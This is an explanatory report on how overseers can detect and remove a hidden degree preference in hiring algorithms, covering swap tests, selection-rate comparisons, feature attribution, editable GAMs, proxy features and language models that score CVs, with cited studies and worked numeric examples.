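CV length can distort a test of a hiring filter. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool that a Dutch platform for academic vacancies uses to suggest the order in which a hiring committee reads CVs. They had a language model write 300 test CVs at four levels of quality, and it wrote longer ones for stronger candidates. The shortest CV at the top level had 5,263 characters and the longest at any other level had 5,243, so anyone could have picked out the top 75 by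 character count alone. The researchers then generated a new set, limited to 700 to 800 words per CV. Length mattered much less in this set, but counting mentions of the publication venues named in the job advert now separated the levels almost perfectly. If the graduates in a test set also have longer CVs, an overseer could conclude that a tool has a degree rule when it actually favours length.

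Some tools, especially those that use language models, also give the same CV a different score each time. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore scores the unchanged CVs in several runs. The overseer can then check whether a swap changes the score by more than the variation between these runs.

### Comparing graduates and non-graduates with similar experience

An overseer can also look for a degree rule in the records of real applicants. The overseer sorts everyone who applied for a job into groups with similar experience, then compares how often graduates and non-graduates were selected within each group. This requires complete records, including those of rejected applicants, but no access to the model.

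Experience matters here because people without degrees may have spent more years at work. In these invented figures, the overall rates conceal a large gap:

| Experience | Graduates who went forward | Non-graduates who went forward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under three years | 160 of 800 (20%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.25 |
| Three years or more | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 0.89 |

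The overall ratio of 0.89 would not raise concern under the four-fifths rule, yet non-graduates do far worse than graduates with similar experience.

Combining different jobs can hide a gap in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and so looks fair on average. This is why Bommasani and colleagues examined the pymetrics positions one at a time. They had enough data on race to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 17.6% fell short of the four-fifths standard by a statistically significant margin. With so many tests, some gaps will look significant by chance. Correcting for this lowered the share to 10.6%, the one in ten mentioned earlier. These positions received about a quarter of all applications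 from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced.

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. Checking for a degree rule is easier, because most CVs mention education. The researchers also depended on a supplier that volunteered its records and agreed not to edit or veto their work. They worry that their findings will discourage other suppliers from doing the same.

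*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona Activa, directly compared selection rates by education. Barcelona Activa is the city's development agency and matches jobseekers with employers. Its staff search a commercial platform, TalentClue, for suitable people and then draw up shortlists. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022. Candidates with higher education were shortlisted 40–42% less often than high-school graduates, the opposite of what a degree requirement would produce.

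Galdón-Clavell suggests that many vacancies may have been entry-level, or that the filtering penalised people who seemed overqualified. The data aren't enough to test these explanations because they don't include candidates' work experience or skills. Overqualification also doesn't explain why people recorded as "Training Not Completed" did about as badly as people with bachelor's and postgraduate degrees. The gap probably affects women more than men, because women made up 58–62% of several higher-education categories but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate.

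The audit also could not separate the software's influence from the staff's. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches candidates to vacancies, and the agency kept no record of which filters its staff used or whom the searches left out. Comparing selection rates can reveal and measure a gap, but finding the cause usually takes another method, such as a swap test.

The results can also go out of date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, although nobody documented any retraining or deliberate fix. An employer that makes this comparison only once could easily miss a later change.

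The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), audited several providers of recruitment tools with their consent and made almost 300 recommendations, including that they process personal information fairly and explain to candidates how the tools use it. The companies accepted all of the recommendations at least in part, but this does not prove that any tool's results changed.

### Feature attribution

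Feature attribution divides an applicant's score among the details that produced it. SHAP, a widely used method, borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. It starts from a baseline, usually the average applicant, adds the details in every possible order, and averages how much each one moves the score.

For a simple formula like the invented one, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If 60% of applicants have degrees, the average value for degree is 0.6, so the degree feature contributes 2.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.5 points to a non-graduate's score and 2.5 × (1 − 0.6) = +1.0 to a graduate's. An overseer who saw −1.5 next to "degree" on many rejections would have good reason to investigate.

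The overseer needs to know which features the model uses and to run it on many altered inputs, and will often need the supplier's help to do this. Suppliers tend to treat their models as intellectual property, and Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* reports that ZipRecruiter and Oracle declined to discuss how their screening software works. Customers may have more leverage than journalists. According to the same article, the model that favoured people named Jared who played lacrosse came to light in 2018, when a client of a Minneapolis law firm was vetting it.

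Attribution becomes unreliable when features are closely related. Suppose a model's inputs include both degrees and graduate internships, but its score depends only on the internships. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP. The interventional version credits only the features the model uses, so the degree would get zero. The conditional version also credits features correlated with those, so the degree would get a share. The zero helps an engineer decide which feature to edit, but a manager could misread it as proof that the tool treats non-graduates equally.

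*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that splitting credit between an attribute and its proxies can also obscure the true source of discrimination. If a CV contains six traces of a university education and each gets a small share of the credit, none may appear near the top of the list.

An audit's result can also depend on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features are nearly interchangeable, two independent audits will half the time reach opposite conclusions about the model's reliance on a proxy. Retraining on the same data with a different random starting point can reverse the two features' order of importance. The proposed remedy is to train many models and combine their attributions, but an employer that buys its software from a supplier usually can't do this alone.

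### Fitting a small decision tree

The overseer can also build a simple model that imitates the complicated one. They run a few thousand applications through the tool, record the results, and fit a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) that predicts those results from details a person can understand. They then check how often the tree matches the tool on applications not used to fit it. This method requires only the applications and the tool's results, which an employer may already have.

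For the invented model, three questions are enough:

1. Does the applicant have a degree? If not, reject them.
2. Did they get at least one point on the skills test? If so, invite them.
3. If they got no points, do they have at least two and a half years of experience? If so, invite them; otherwise, reject them.

This tree gives the same result as the formula for every possible applicant, and its first question is the degree rule that nobody wrote.

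Real models are rarely this simple, so the overseer has to choose between a tree that is easy to read and one that matches the tool closely. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a single imitation of a whole model can hide areas where the model behaves differently. Suppose a tool rejects non-graduates only for laboratory jobs, which attract 2% of applications. A tree that missed this rule could still match the tool 98% of the time. Reading the applications on which the tree and the tool disagree would help, as would fitting a separate tree for each job. At Amazon, separate trees would have meant up to 500 of them, each able to include only a handful of the 50,000 terms.

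A close match is also weak evidence that the rule is a good one. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple models to neural networks and found that some closely matched the networks' outputs without capturing what made the networks better at predicting. In several cases, these fitted models predicted worse than simple models trained directly on the data. A tree with a degree question at the top therefore shows how a tool selects people, but an employer can't use it as evidence that graduates do the job better.

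### Reading a random sample of rejections

The least technical method is to read some of the applications the tool rejected. The overseer picks files at random from all the rejected non-graduates, judges each against the needs of the job, and counts the strong candidates. The selection has to be random because files that come to light through complaints may be quite unlike the rest. This method requires the files and a record of whom the tool rejected. Barcelona Activa could not have used it for the people its searches left out, because it didn't know who they were.

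Suppose 5% of the rejected non-graduates are strong candidates. Each random file then has a 95% chance of not being one of them, and the chance that 59 files include no strong candidate is 0.95^59, or about 5%. The overseer therefore has a 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95% chance of drawing at least one. Rarer mistakes require more reading:

| Share of rejected non-graduates who are strong candidates | Files needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
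|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Finding no strong candidates in 59 files is good evidence that their share is below 5%, but it doesn't rule out a smaller share. If the share were 1%, a sample of 59 would contain no strong candidates more than half the time. An employer that had rejected 10,000 non-graduates would still have turned away 100 strong candidates.

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every strong candidate. If the reader misses half of them, the chance of finding one in 59 files falls from 95% to about 78%, and it takes 119 files to get back to 95%. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, report that the HR staff they worked with at a large European company aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. At that pace, 59 files take about an hour, but an overseer who reads so quickly may overlook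 the same people a hurried recruiter would. Alvarez and colleagues also simulate screeners who become less consistent as they tire, so that similar candidates are assessed differently depending on their place in the pile. Having two readers go through the files in different random orders would reduce this problem. Hiding the tool's scores and mixing in some applications it accepted would also help, because the readers wouldn't know which people it turned down.

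Suppose the fortieth file comes from a non-graduate with five years of experience and full marks on the skills test. The tool has clearly made an error, but the missing degree may not be the cause. The tool might have misread the file, failed to recognise a job title, or penalised a gap between jobs. It might also reject strong graduates just as often, which the overseer can check by reading a random sample of rejected graduates' files.

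The quickest next step is to add a degree to this file and score it again. If the result changes, the degree was decisive for this applicant, though perhaps only because the score was close to the threshold. The overseer then has to make the same change in many other files. In the invented example, the score would rise by 2.5 points every time, so the overseer would learn both the rule and its weight.

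## Changing the rule inside a model that people can read

An overseer who learns that a degree adds 2.5 points to every score will probably want to change that number. This is easy in the invented model, which has only three weights and a constant, but much harder in a neural network, where a preference for graduates may be spread over thousands of numbers that mean nothing on their own. Some researchers have therefore built models that predict about as well as the complicated ones but have parts a person can read and edit separately. Most of the early work on these models was in medicine.

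### A score made of separate curves

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one detail about a person, such as years of experience, into points. For a yes-or-no prediction, the total is the logarithm of the odds, as in the invented example. That example is a simple GAM in which every curve is a straight line. In a more flexible GAM, the first two years of experience could add many points and the tenth year none.

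Because the model only adds the curves together, an editor can change one without altering the others. The editor can also see exactly how much each value of a feature contributes to the score, without the estimates used in feature attribution for a more complicated model.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a modern GAM. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it is about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests, two popular methods that combine too many decision trees for anyone to follow.

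Some of these models also include terms for pairs of features, which a person can view as heat maps. Anyone editing the model has to check these too. If a hiring model gave graduates extra points only for laboratory jobs, that preference would be in the term that combines degree and job, and flattening the degree curve would not remove it.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

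The best-known argument for editable models comes from a US project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But a simpler system, trained on the same kind of data to produce readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

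*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

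The researchers knew several ways to stop the neural network from making this mistake, such as removing the asthma feature. But they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. They used logistic regression instead, which was less accurate but had weights that people could read.

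Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pair terms on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. The GAM gave a patient who died a higher predicted risk than one who survived 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest and 84.3% for logistic regression. It also learned the asthma rule, but this time anybody looking at the curves could see it. An expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

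In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which only wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment. Similarly, the invented hiring model accurately predicts what recruiters used to do, which is useful to someone studying recruiters but is a poor reason to reject an applicant. Removing the degree rule will probably make the model worse at predicting the old decisions, but that is not a reason to keep the rule.

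People need to know how the data were recorded to read the curves correctly. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. A hiring database might likewise record a 0 both for applicants without a degree and for those who skipped the question.

The number of curves is also a problem. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or by how much each one adds to a particular patient's score. In a hiring filter, sorting would help an overseer find a large effect from a degree, but not one divided among fifty small terms.

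### Editing the curves with GAM Changer

Editing a GAM used to require writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which displays each curve in a web browser and lets the user reshape it with a mouse. After selecting part of a curve, the user can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with a neighbouring part or delete its effect. Another of its tools makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

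A doctor on the team used it to edit a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 children to predict whether doctors had treated each child for sepsis. It therefore learned from doctors' past decisions, much as a hiring model learns from recruiters'. Its predicted risk dipped for children with temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, which would make these children look healthier than they were. The doctor flattened the dip and smoothed out several others, saying that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

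Wang and colleagues also edited the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, so that the model treated patients with asthma as having average risk on that feature. They called this edit conservative, since asthma might well increase the risk. The predicted risk also fell sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger, so the team raised it to match slightly younger patients.

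After this last edit, overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly classified two of them as likely to die. The tool can calculate accuracy for the affected people alone, and it compares their other characteristics with everyone else's. In this case, the affected patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

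Seven data scientists then tried GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. All seven gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, though they had volunteered through the website of a GAM software project and were probably sympathetic to the idea. They disagreed more about how to edit the model. It gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five participants thought this made sense because such people had little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people shouldn't get lower scores for having no debt. Another kept the general trend but smoothed small bumps in the curve, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. One of the two who raised the scores warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

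### Newer editable models

Researchers have since applied the same approach outside medicine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses EBMs to find unusually high storm clouds in satellite images. It points out that retraining a model that nobody can read does not guarantee the desired change, whereas an expert can edit an EBM directly and then measure the result. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) edits the curves of a model that predicts how far the ground moves sideways in an earthquake, but only for features whose physical effects experts understand well. A hiring manager has no equivalent of physics for deciding how many points a degree should get.

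*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to edit a neural network. The system, CoExplain, builds a decision tree that imitates the network. The user rewrites the tree's rules, and the software converts the new rules back into a network. If the user asks for help, it can also adjust the cut-off values or rearrange the tree to improve accuracy. In a study with 43 participants, people who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. People using CoExplain needed fewer edits and less time than those who edited entirely by hand.

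Before building their tool, Chen and colleagues watched 14 university students and other young adults write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over the more accurate rules the researchers had supplied as a guide. One participant said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." This is encouraging if the person knows something the data don't show. But a recruiter convinced that graduates work harder could use the tool to add a degree rule to a model that didn't have one.

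### Editing the degree rule by hand

In the invented model, the first edit is to set the degree weight to 0. This alone would make the model reject everybody, as removing the degree field did, so the constant must also rise from −3.

Caruana and colleagues' models avoid this problem because each curve averages zero across the training data and the constant holds the average score. Deleting a curve therefore leaves the average score unchanged. If half of the applicants in the invented example are graduates, the degree's 2.5 points add 1.25 to the average score, so removing the degree this way would change the constant from −3 to −3 + 1.25 = −1.75.

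The employer may still want a different constant, because keeping the average score the same doesn't keep the number of invitations the same. If it chooses −1.5, the formula becomes:

Score = −1.5 + 0.2 × years of experience + 0.5 × skills test

| Applicant | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| No degree, five years, three test points | −0.5, rejected | 1.0, invited |
| Degree, five years, three test points | 2.0, invited | 1.0, invited |
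| Degree, two years, two test points | 0.9, invited | −0.1, rejected |
| Degree, no experience, one test point | 0, invited | −1.0, rejected |

The strongest non-graduate now gets an interview, and some graduates lose theirs. Suppose that experience is spread evenly between 0 and 5 years, that each test score is equally common, and that neither depends on whether someone has a degree. The change to the model then lowers the share of graduates who get an interview from 87.5% to 37.5% and raises the share of non-graduates from zero to 37.5%.

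A constant of −0.5 would apply the graduates' old standard to everyone, so the employer would still invite every graduate it used to invite. But this would double the number of invitations. The choice of constant therefore depends on how many people the employer is willing to interview, and data about past recruiters cannot settle it.

This is a criteria change, because the new formula applies to every later applicant. A score of 0 used to mean that recruiters would have invited half of the applicants with that score, but now it only marks the cutoff the employer chose.

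### How an internship brings the rule back

Suppose an engineer deletes the degree from the data and refits the model to the old scores, instead of editing the formula by hand. The data also include whether each applicant has done an internship, which the old model ignored. In this example, 80% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates list one.

Out of every 100 applicants, 40 graduates and 5 non-graduates have an internship. Graduates therefore make up 40 of the 45 people with one (89%), but only 10 of the 55 people without one (18%). The engineer uses least squares, a standard method that chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error. Experience and test scores are unrelated to degrees and internships here, so their weights stay the same. The refitted model can no longer see who has a degree, so it gives each of the two groups the average number of points that the degree used to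 add:

- People with an internship get 2.5 × 0.89 ≈ 2.22 points.
- People without one get 2.5 × 0.18 ≈ 0.45 points.

The difference is about 1.77 points, or 71% of the old degree weight. The new formula is:

Score = −2.55 + 1.77 × internship + 0.2 × years of experience + 0.5 × skills test

The highest possible score without an internship is −2.55 + 1 + 1.5 = −0.05, so the model rejects everyone who lacks one, including 90% of non-graduates and 20% of graduates. With experience and test scores spread as before, the model invites about 59% of graduates and 7% of non-graduates. Although the model has no term for a degree, the ratio of these rates is 0.125, far below the four-fifths standard.

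Editing the old formula by hand left the internship with no weight. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the curves of other features related to it. It can therefore be better to keep the degree in the data while fitting the model and set its weight to 0 afterwards. In this example, a model fitted with both features would give the degree its full 2.5 points and the internship nothing, so setting the degree's weight to 0 would remove the rule completely. Real recruiters may also have favoured internships, in which case the internship would keep some weight, and someone would have to decide whether the job justifies it.

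An employer can also test features for this problem before training. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, proposes checking whether any value of a feature strongly suggests that a person belongs to a particular group. The Bayes factor measures the strength of this evidence. It is the share of the group with that value divided by the share of everyone else with it. For the internship, this is 80% / 10% = 8.

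The organisation decides how high the Bayes factor can go before a feature counts as a proxy. If half of applicants are graduates, a limit of 19 would flag the internship only if at least 95% of the people who have done it were graduates. The true figure is 89%, so the internship would pass the test even though it can restore the whole bar on people who have not done it. Because the test examines one feature at a time, it could also miss several weak proxies that work together.

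Lenders often delete the features that fail such tests and so lose useful information. Sharma proposes adjusting them instead. For instance, a long credit history can reveal that an applicant is old. A lender that caps its length can still use some of the information without learning who the oldest applicants are. An employer might similarly change the criterion "internship" to "any supervised work experience", so that apprenticeships count too. Sharma tested the method on artificial and public data and found that the adjusted features revealed less about group membership and still improved predictions.

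### Penalising a score that gives away the degree

Another option is to change the training objective. Regularization does this by adding a penalty to the error that training minimises. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes using it to neutralise what an attribute contributes to the output, even when the influence comes through proxies.

A penalty on the degree weight alone would fail, because the model could shift the points to the internship. The penalty has to apply to the scores. In the invented example, one could add λ × (gap)² to the average squared error, where the gap is the difference between the average scores of graduates and non-graduates, and λ sets how much the gap matters:

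| λ | Internship weight | Gap in average scores | Best score without an internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.24 | −0.05, rejected |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.48, invited |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.71, invited |

As λ grows, the model approaches the hand-edited formula with a constant of −1.75. Unlike the hand edit, this method doesn't require anyone to identify the proxies first, but it needs data on who has a degree, so an employer that has deleted the education field can't use it.

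The main risk is that the penalty also reduces the weight of useful criteria. If graduates scored higher on the skills test, the test would also widen the gap between graduates and non-graduates, so training would reduce its weight even if it measured exactly what the job needs. Comparing graduates with non-graduates who have similar test scores and experience would avoid this. A penalty changes the criteria for everyone, and if an applicant's result changes, no one can tell them which edit was responsible.

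### Turning a rule into training data

Some employers can retrain a model but can't edit its inner workings. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed *FROTE* for this situation. An expert writes a feedback rule, such as "if an applicant has no degree but has at least three years of experience and at least two test points, invite them". The software then changes the training data so that a model trained on it follows the rule more closely.

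The software first relabels past applicants whom the rule covers, if the employer allows changes to the records. It then invents new applicants by picking a real one who fits the rule, finding a similar one who also fits, and creating a third between them. From two non-graduates with three and five years of experience, it might create one with four. The rule determines the label, which is "invite" in this case. After each batch, the software retrains the model and keeps the batch only if the model does better on a combined measure that includes how well it follows the rule and how accurate it is for applicants the rule doesn't cover.

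If the records contain too few applicants who fit, the software temporarily drops some of the rule's conditions to find similar people. This matters for a company that never considered non-graduates. In tests on eight public datasets, the invented cases helped most when the original data contained no examples covered by the rules. But when too many were added, the loss in overall accuracy eventually outweighed the gain.

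Alkan and colleagues compared their method, FROTE, with Overlay, an earlier tool that leaves the model unchanged and works like a patch. When an application matches a feedback rule, one version of Overlay alters the application before the model scores it, and the other applies the rule's answer directly. FROTE did better in the reported comparisons, especially against the second version. The tests used artificial rules that often contradicted the original model, so Overlay might do better with smaller corrections. Overlay also works immediately because it needs no retraining, but a system with dozens of patches becomes hard to maintain.

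Both methods change the criteria for everyone the rule covers. FROTE uses invented applicants to train the model to follow an expert's judgment that experienced non-graduates should get interviews. These invented applicants provide no evidence about whether such people do the job well.

### Correcting the steps in between

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make a prediction in two stages. The first stage takes raw input, such as an X-ray, and estimates a set of concepts that people have named. The second stage calculates the result from these concepts alone. A hiring version might estimate from a CV whether the applicant can manage a budget, write software and speak German, and then combine these estimates into a score.

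A person can intervene at either stage, with very different effects. Suppose the model misses that an applicant learned to program at work. If a recruiter changes "writes software" from no to yes, the model computes a new score for this applicant only. The correction is an override, though a better-informed one than just reversing the rejection, and the next self-taught programmer will have the same problem. An engineer can change the criteria for every applicant by changing how many points "writes software" is worth or by deleting a "has a degree" concept from the second stage.

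The names of the concepts can be misleading, because researchers have found that the estimates sometimes carry extra information from the raw input. If the first stage learned to recognise programmers partly from the names of universities, it would give a graduate a higher estimate for programming than an equally skilled non-graduate, even if the degree concept were deleted. An overseer could check for this by adding a degree to a CV and seeing whether the estimates for any other concepts change.

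### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

None of these edits reveals how well non-graduates would do the job. For that, the employer has to let some of them through. The exploring model in Li and colleagues' study does this by adding a bonus to the predicted chance that an applicant would be hired if interviewed:

Score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose details are rare in the training data. The effect is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose that a model has data on 1,000 past interviewees, and that having a degree is the only detail it records. The formula gives a non-graduate the following bonus:

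| Non-graduates among the 1,000 | Bonus for a non-graduate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62 percentage points |
| 100 | 19 percentage points |
| 500 | 6 percentage points |

If the model predicts an 11% chance for a non-graduate and 60% for a graduate, the bonus is large enough to rank the non-graduate first when only 10 past interviewees lacked degrees. Once 100 non-graduates have been interviewed, the bonus is too small to make up the difference, so non-graduates will keep getting interviews only if the earlier ones did well enough to raise the prediction. Li and colleagues make the same point about the Black and Hispanic applicants in their study, whose gains would not last if they turned out to be weaker candidates.

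Over the 16 months the study simulated, the exploring model picked more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and its picks were more likely to be hired. Both this model and the ordinary one picked more women than the recruiters did. The recruiters' own judgement seems to have added little. The company assigned applications to them at random, and strict recruiters' picks were no more likely to be hired than lenient recruiters' picks.

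There is some evidence that this reflects more than the company's own hiring habits. Among the few hired workers with performance ratings, Li and colleagues found that both models' scores matched the ratings better than the scores of a model that imitated recruiters. They describe this result as only suggestive. When they simulated changes in applicant quality over time, exploring also helped the model learn about those changes.

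The study replayed old records, so the model could learn only from applicants whom the company had interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it got results for those five. In live use it would get results for all 50 and learn faster. Li and colleagues knew of no commercial hiring tool that worked this way.

Exploring changes the criteria because it alters how the model ranks everyone and what it learns from the results. An employer that interviews a few rejected non-graduates without recording how they did is only overriding individual decisions. Before exploring, an employer also has to switch off any written degree rule, such as the one at the company Li and colleagues studied, because a bonus can't help an applicant whom a mandatory question has already removed.

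An employer that can't retrain its tool could try the method in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025), which needs no access to the model's workings. The method repeatedly hides random details of each application and rescores it, then reorders the candidates by how uncertain their scores are. But this measures how much the score depends on the details in the application, not how little the model has learned about people like the applicant. If hiding a detail means leaving it blank, hiding the degree field of someone without a degree changes nothing, so the rejection may look quite certain.

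Asking people about uncertain cases also takes time. In the tool that Mohammadi and colleagues audited, members of a hiring committee mark CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and a small model reorders the rest after each mark. A button picks the next CV to mark. At first it picked the CVs whose predicted relevance was least certain. In simulations, a committee that marked 120 CVs this way had to read 82% of the pile to find nearly all the relevant candidates, compared with 69% if it marked 120 at random and 65% if it marked none. Most of the uncertain CVs were irrelevant, and the committee would otherwise have skipped them.

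In this tool, marking a CV as relevant is both a decision about that applicant and a change to the criteria, which reorders all the other CVs for that vacancy. The software deletes the model when the session ends, so a committee that corrects a bias against non-graduates has to correct it again for the next vacancy.

### Checks after an edit

The overseer first repeats the tests that revealed the rule. Adding a degree to an application should now leave the score unchanged, and it does in both the hand-edited model and the one the engineer refitted without the degree. But the refitted model would pass this swap test while still rejecting 90% of non-graduates for lacking an internship. The overseer also has to swap likely proxies for the degree, such as internships, and include some applications that nobody used while making the edit.

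Comparing how often the model invites each group would reveal the internship rule even if nobody had thought of internships. The hand-edited model invites graduates and non-graduates at the same rate, whereas the refitted one invites eight graduates for every non-graduate. The overseer should look separately at the people whose results changed, since two new errors among 28 patients barely changed the pneumonia model's overall accuracy. In the hand-edited model, an applicant with no experience needs full marks on the skills test. Young people are likely to have less experience, so removing the degree rule could put them at a disadvantage they did not have under the old model.

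The employer also needs a record of each version. GAM Changer saves every edit as a snapshot of the model, with the time and a message where the editor can explain the reason for the edit, and it can restore any earlier snapshot. One data scientist in the study said this would help when writing documentation for auditors. In hiring, the record should also show which version screened each applicant, so that the employer can find and reconsider the people the old rule rejected. The record is also important when somebody retrains the model, because training on the old decisions will bring the degree rule back, and the new team may not know that anyone removed it.

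Finally, a second person should review the edit. GAM Changer makes users confirm their own changes before saving, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's safeguards can't prevent someone from adding a harmful bias, by mistake or on purpose. The reviewer should know the job well enough to judge whether two years of experience deserve 0.4 points, and should see the test results as well as the editor's explanation. Reasonable people will sometimes disagree, as the data scientists did about applicants with no debt, so the employer has to decide in advance who can reject an edit or restore the previous version.

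## Language models that read CVs

An engineer could remove the degree rule from the invented formula because the degree had its own weight. A large language model has no separate weight for a degree. It is a neural network with billions of weights, and the ones that process the word "degree" in a CV also process everything else. Developers train the model first to predict the next word in a vast collection of text and then to follow instructions, so an employer can ask it in ordinary language to score a CV, without training anything on its own past hires.

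The criteria behind that score come from three places. The job description may include a degree requirement, the instructions may list what the model should look for or ignore, and the model has tendencies from its training that appear in neither text. An employer can rewrite the job description and the instructions in minutes, but it can't directly see or edit what the model learned in training.

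### From CV to score

A typical system extracts the text of each CV and combines it with the job description and the instructions to form the prompt, which is everything the model receives. The model replies with a score or a choice between applicants, and ordinary software uses the replies to rank applicants or apply a threshold.

An example prompt in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) lists a vacancy's title, skills and salary, followed by a short profile of each applicant. The vacancy doesn't ask for a degree, but every profile has a line for the degree and another for the university. The model must reply with only a name, so the employer would never learn whether those lines affected its choice.

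Instructions to the model often name criteria in general terms. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) asked models for the stronger CV based on "relevance, skills, and experience". *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used five headings, including skill relevance, achievements and cultural fit. Education isn't one of them, but a model could count a degree towards any of the five. Instructions may also give the model a role. One of the roles in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) is a recruiter who values fairness but often relies on intuition when short of time. Earlier research cited in that paper found that an assigned role can bring out biases that a model doesn't show when asked directly.

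*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a tendency that models acquire in training. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same applicants, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average and letters by the least favoured scored 0.53 below. The differences came partly from how readable the letters were and how closely they matched the advert. When the scoring models also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

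Researchers can estimate how much weight a language model gives each feature of a profile without seeing inside the model. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, invented 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers, covering every combination of the features they wanted to test. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated every pair on a 10-point scale. A simple weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in the scores, so in this setting the model behaved much like the invented hiring formula. Having one year of experience instead of the required five lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, while having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by 0.06. Every profile had one of these two degrees, so the study doesn't show the effect of having neither.

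These weights only describe the model's behaviour, so changing 0.06 to 0 in the researchers' equation would not change Gemini. The weights also depend on the task. The penalty for inexperience was larger when the client was a big company. When the model ranked developers side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, it relied more on how well their skills matched and on personal characteristics, a category in which the researchers include education.

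### Tests in which one applicant is clearly better

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models choose the better-qualified applicant. People rarely agree on which of two real CVs is better, so the researchers constructed pairs with a known answer. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications, write a CV that met every requirement, and make better or worse versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. Nine models compared the CVs in pairs and could decline to choose. About a third of the 6,809 pairs differed in qualifications. The rest represented equally qualified people of different races or genders.

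The table shows how often four of the models picked the better applicant in unequal pairs. Each range covers the results from two sets of CVs, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
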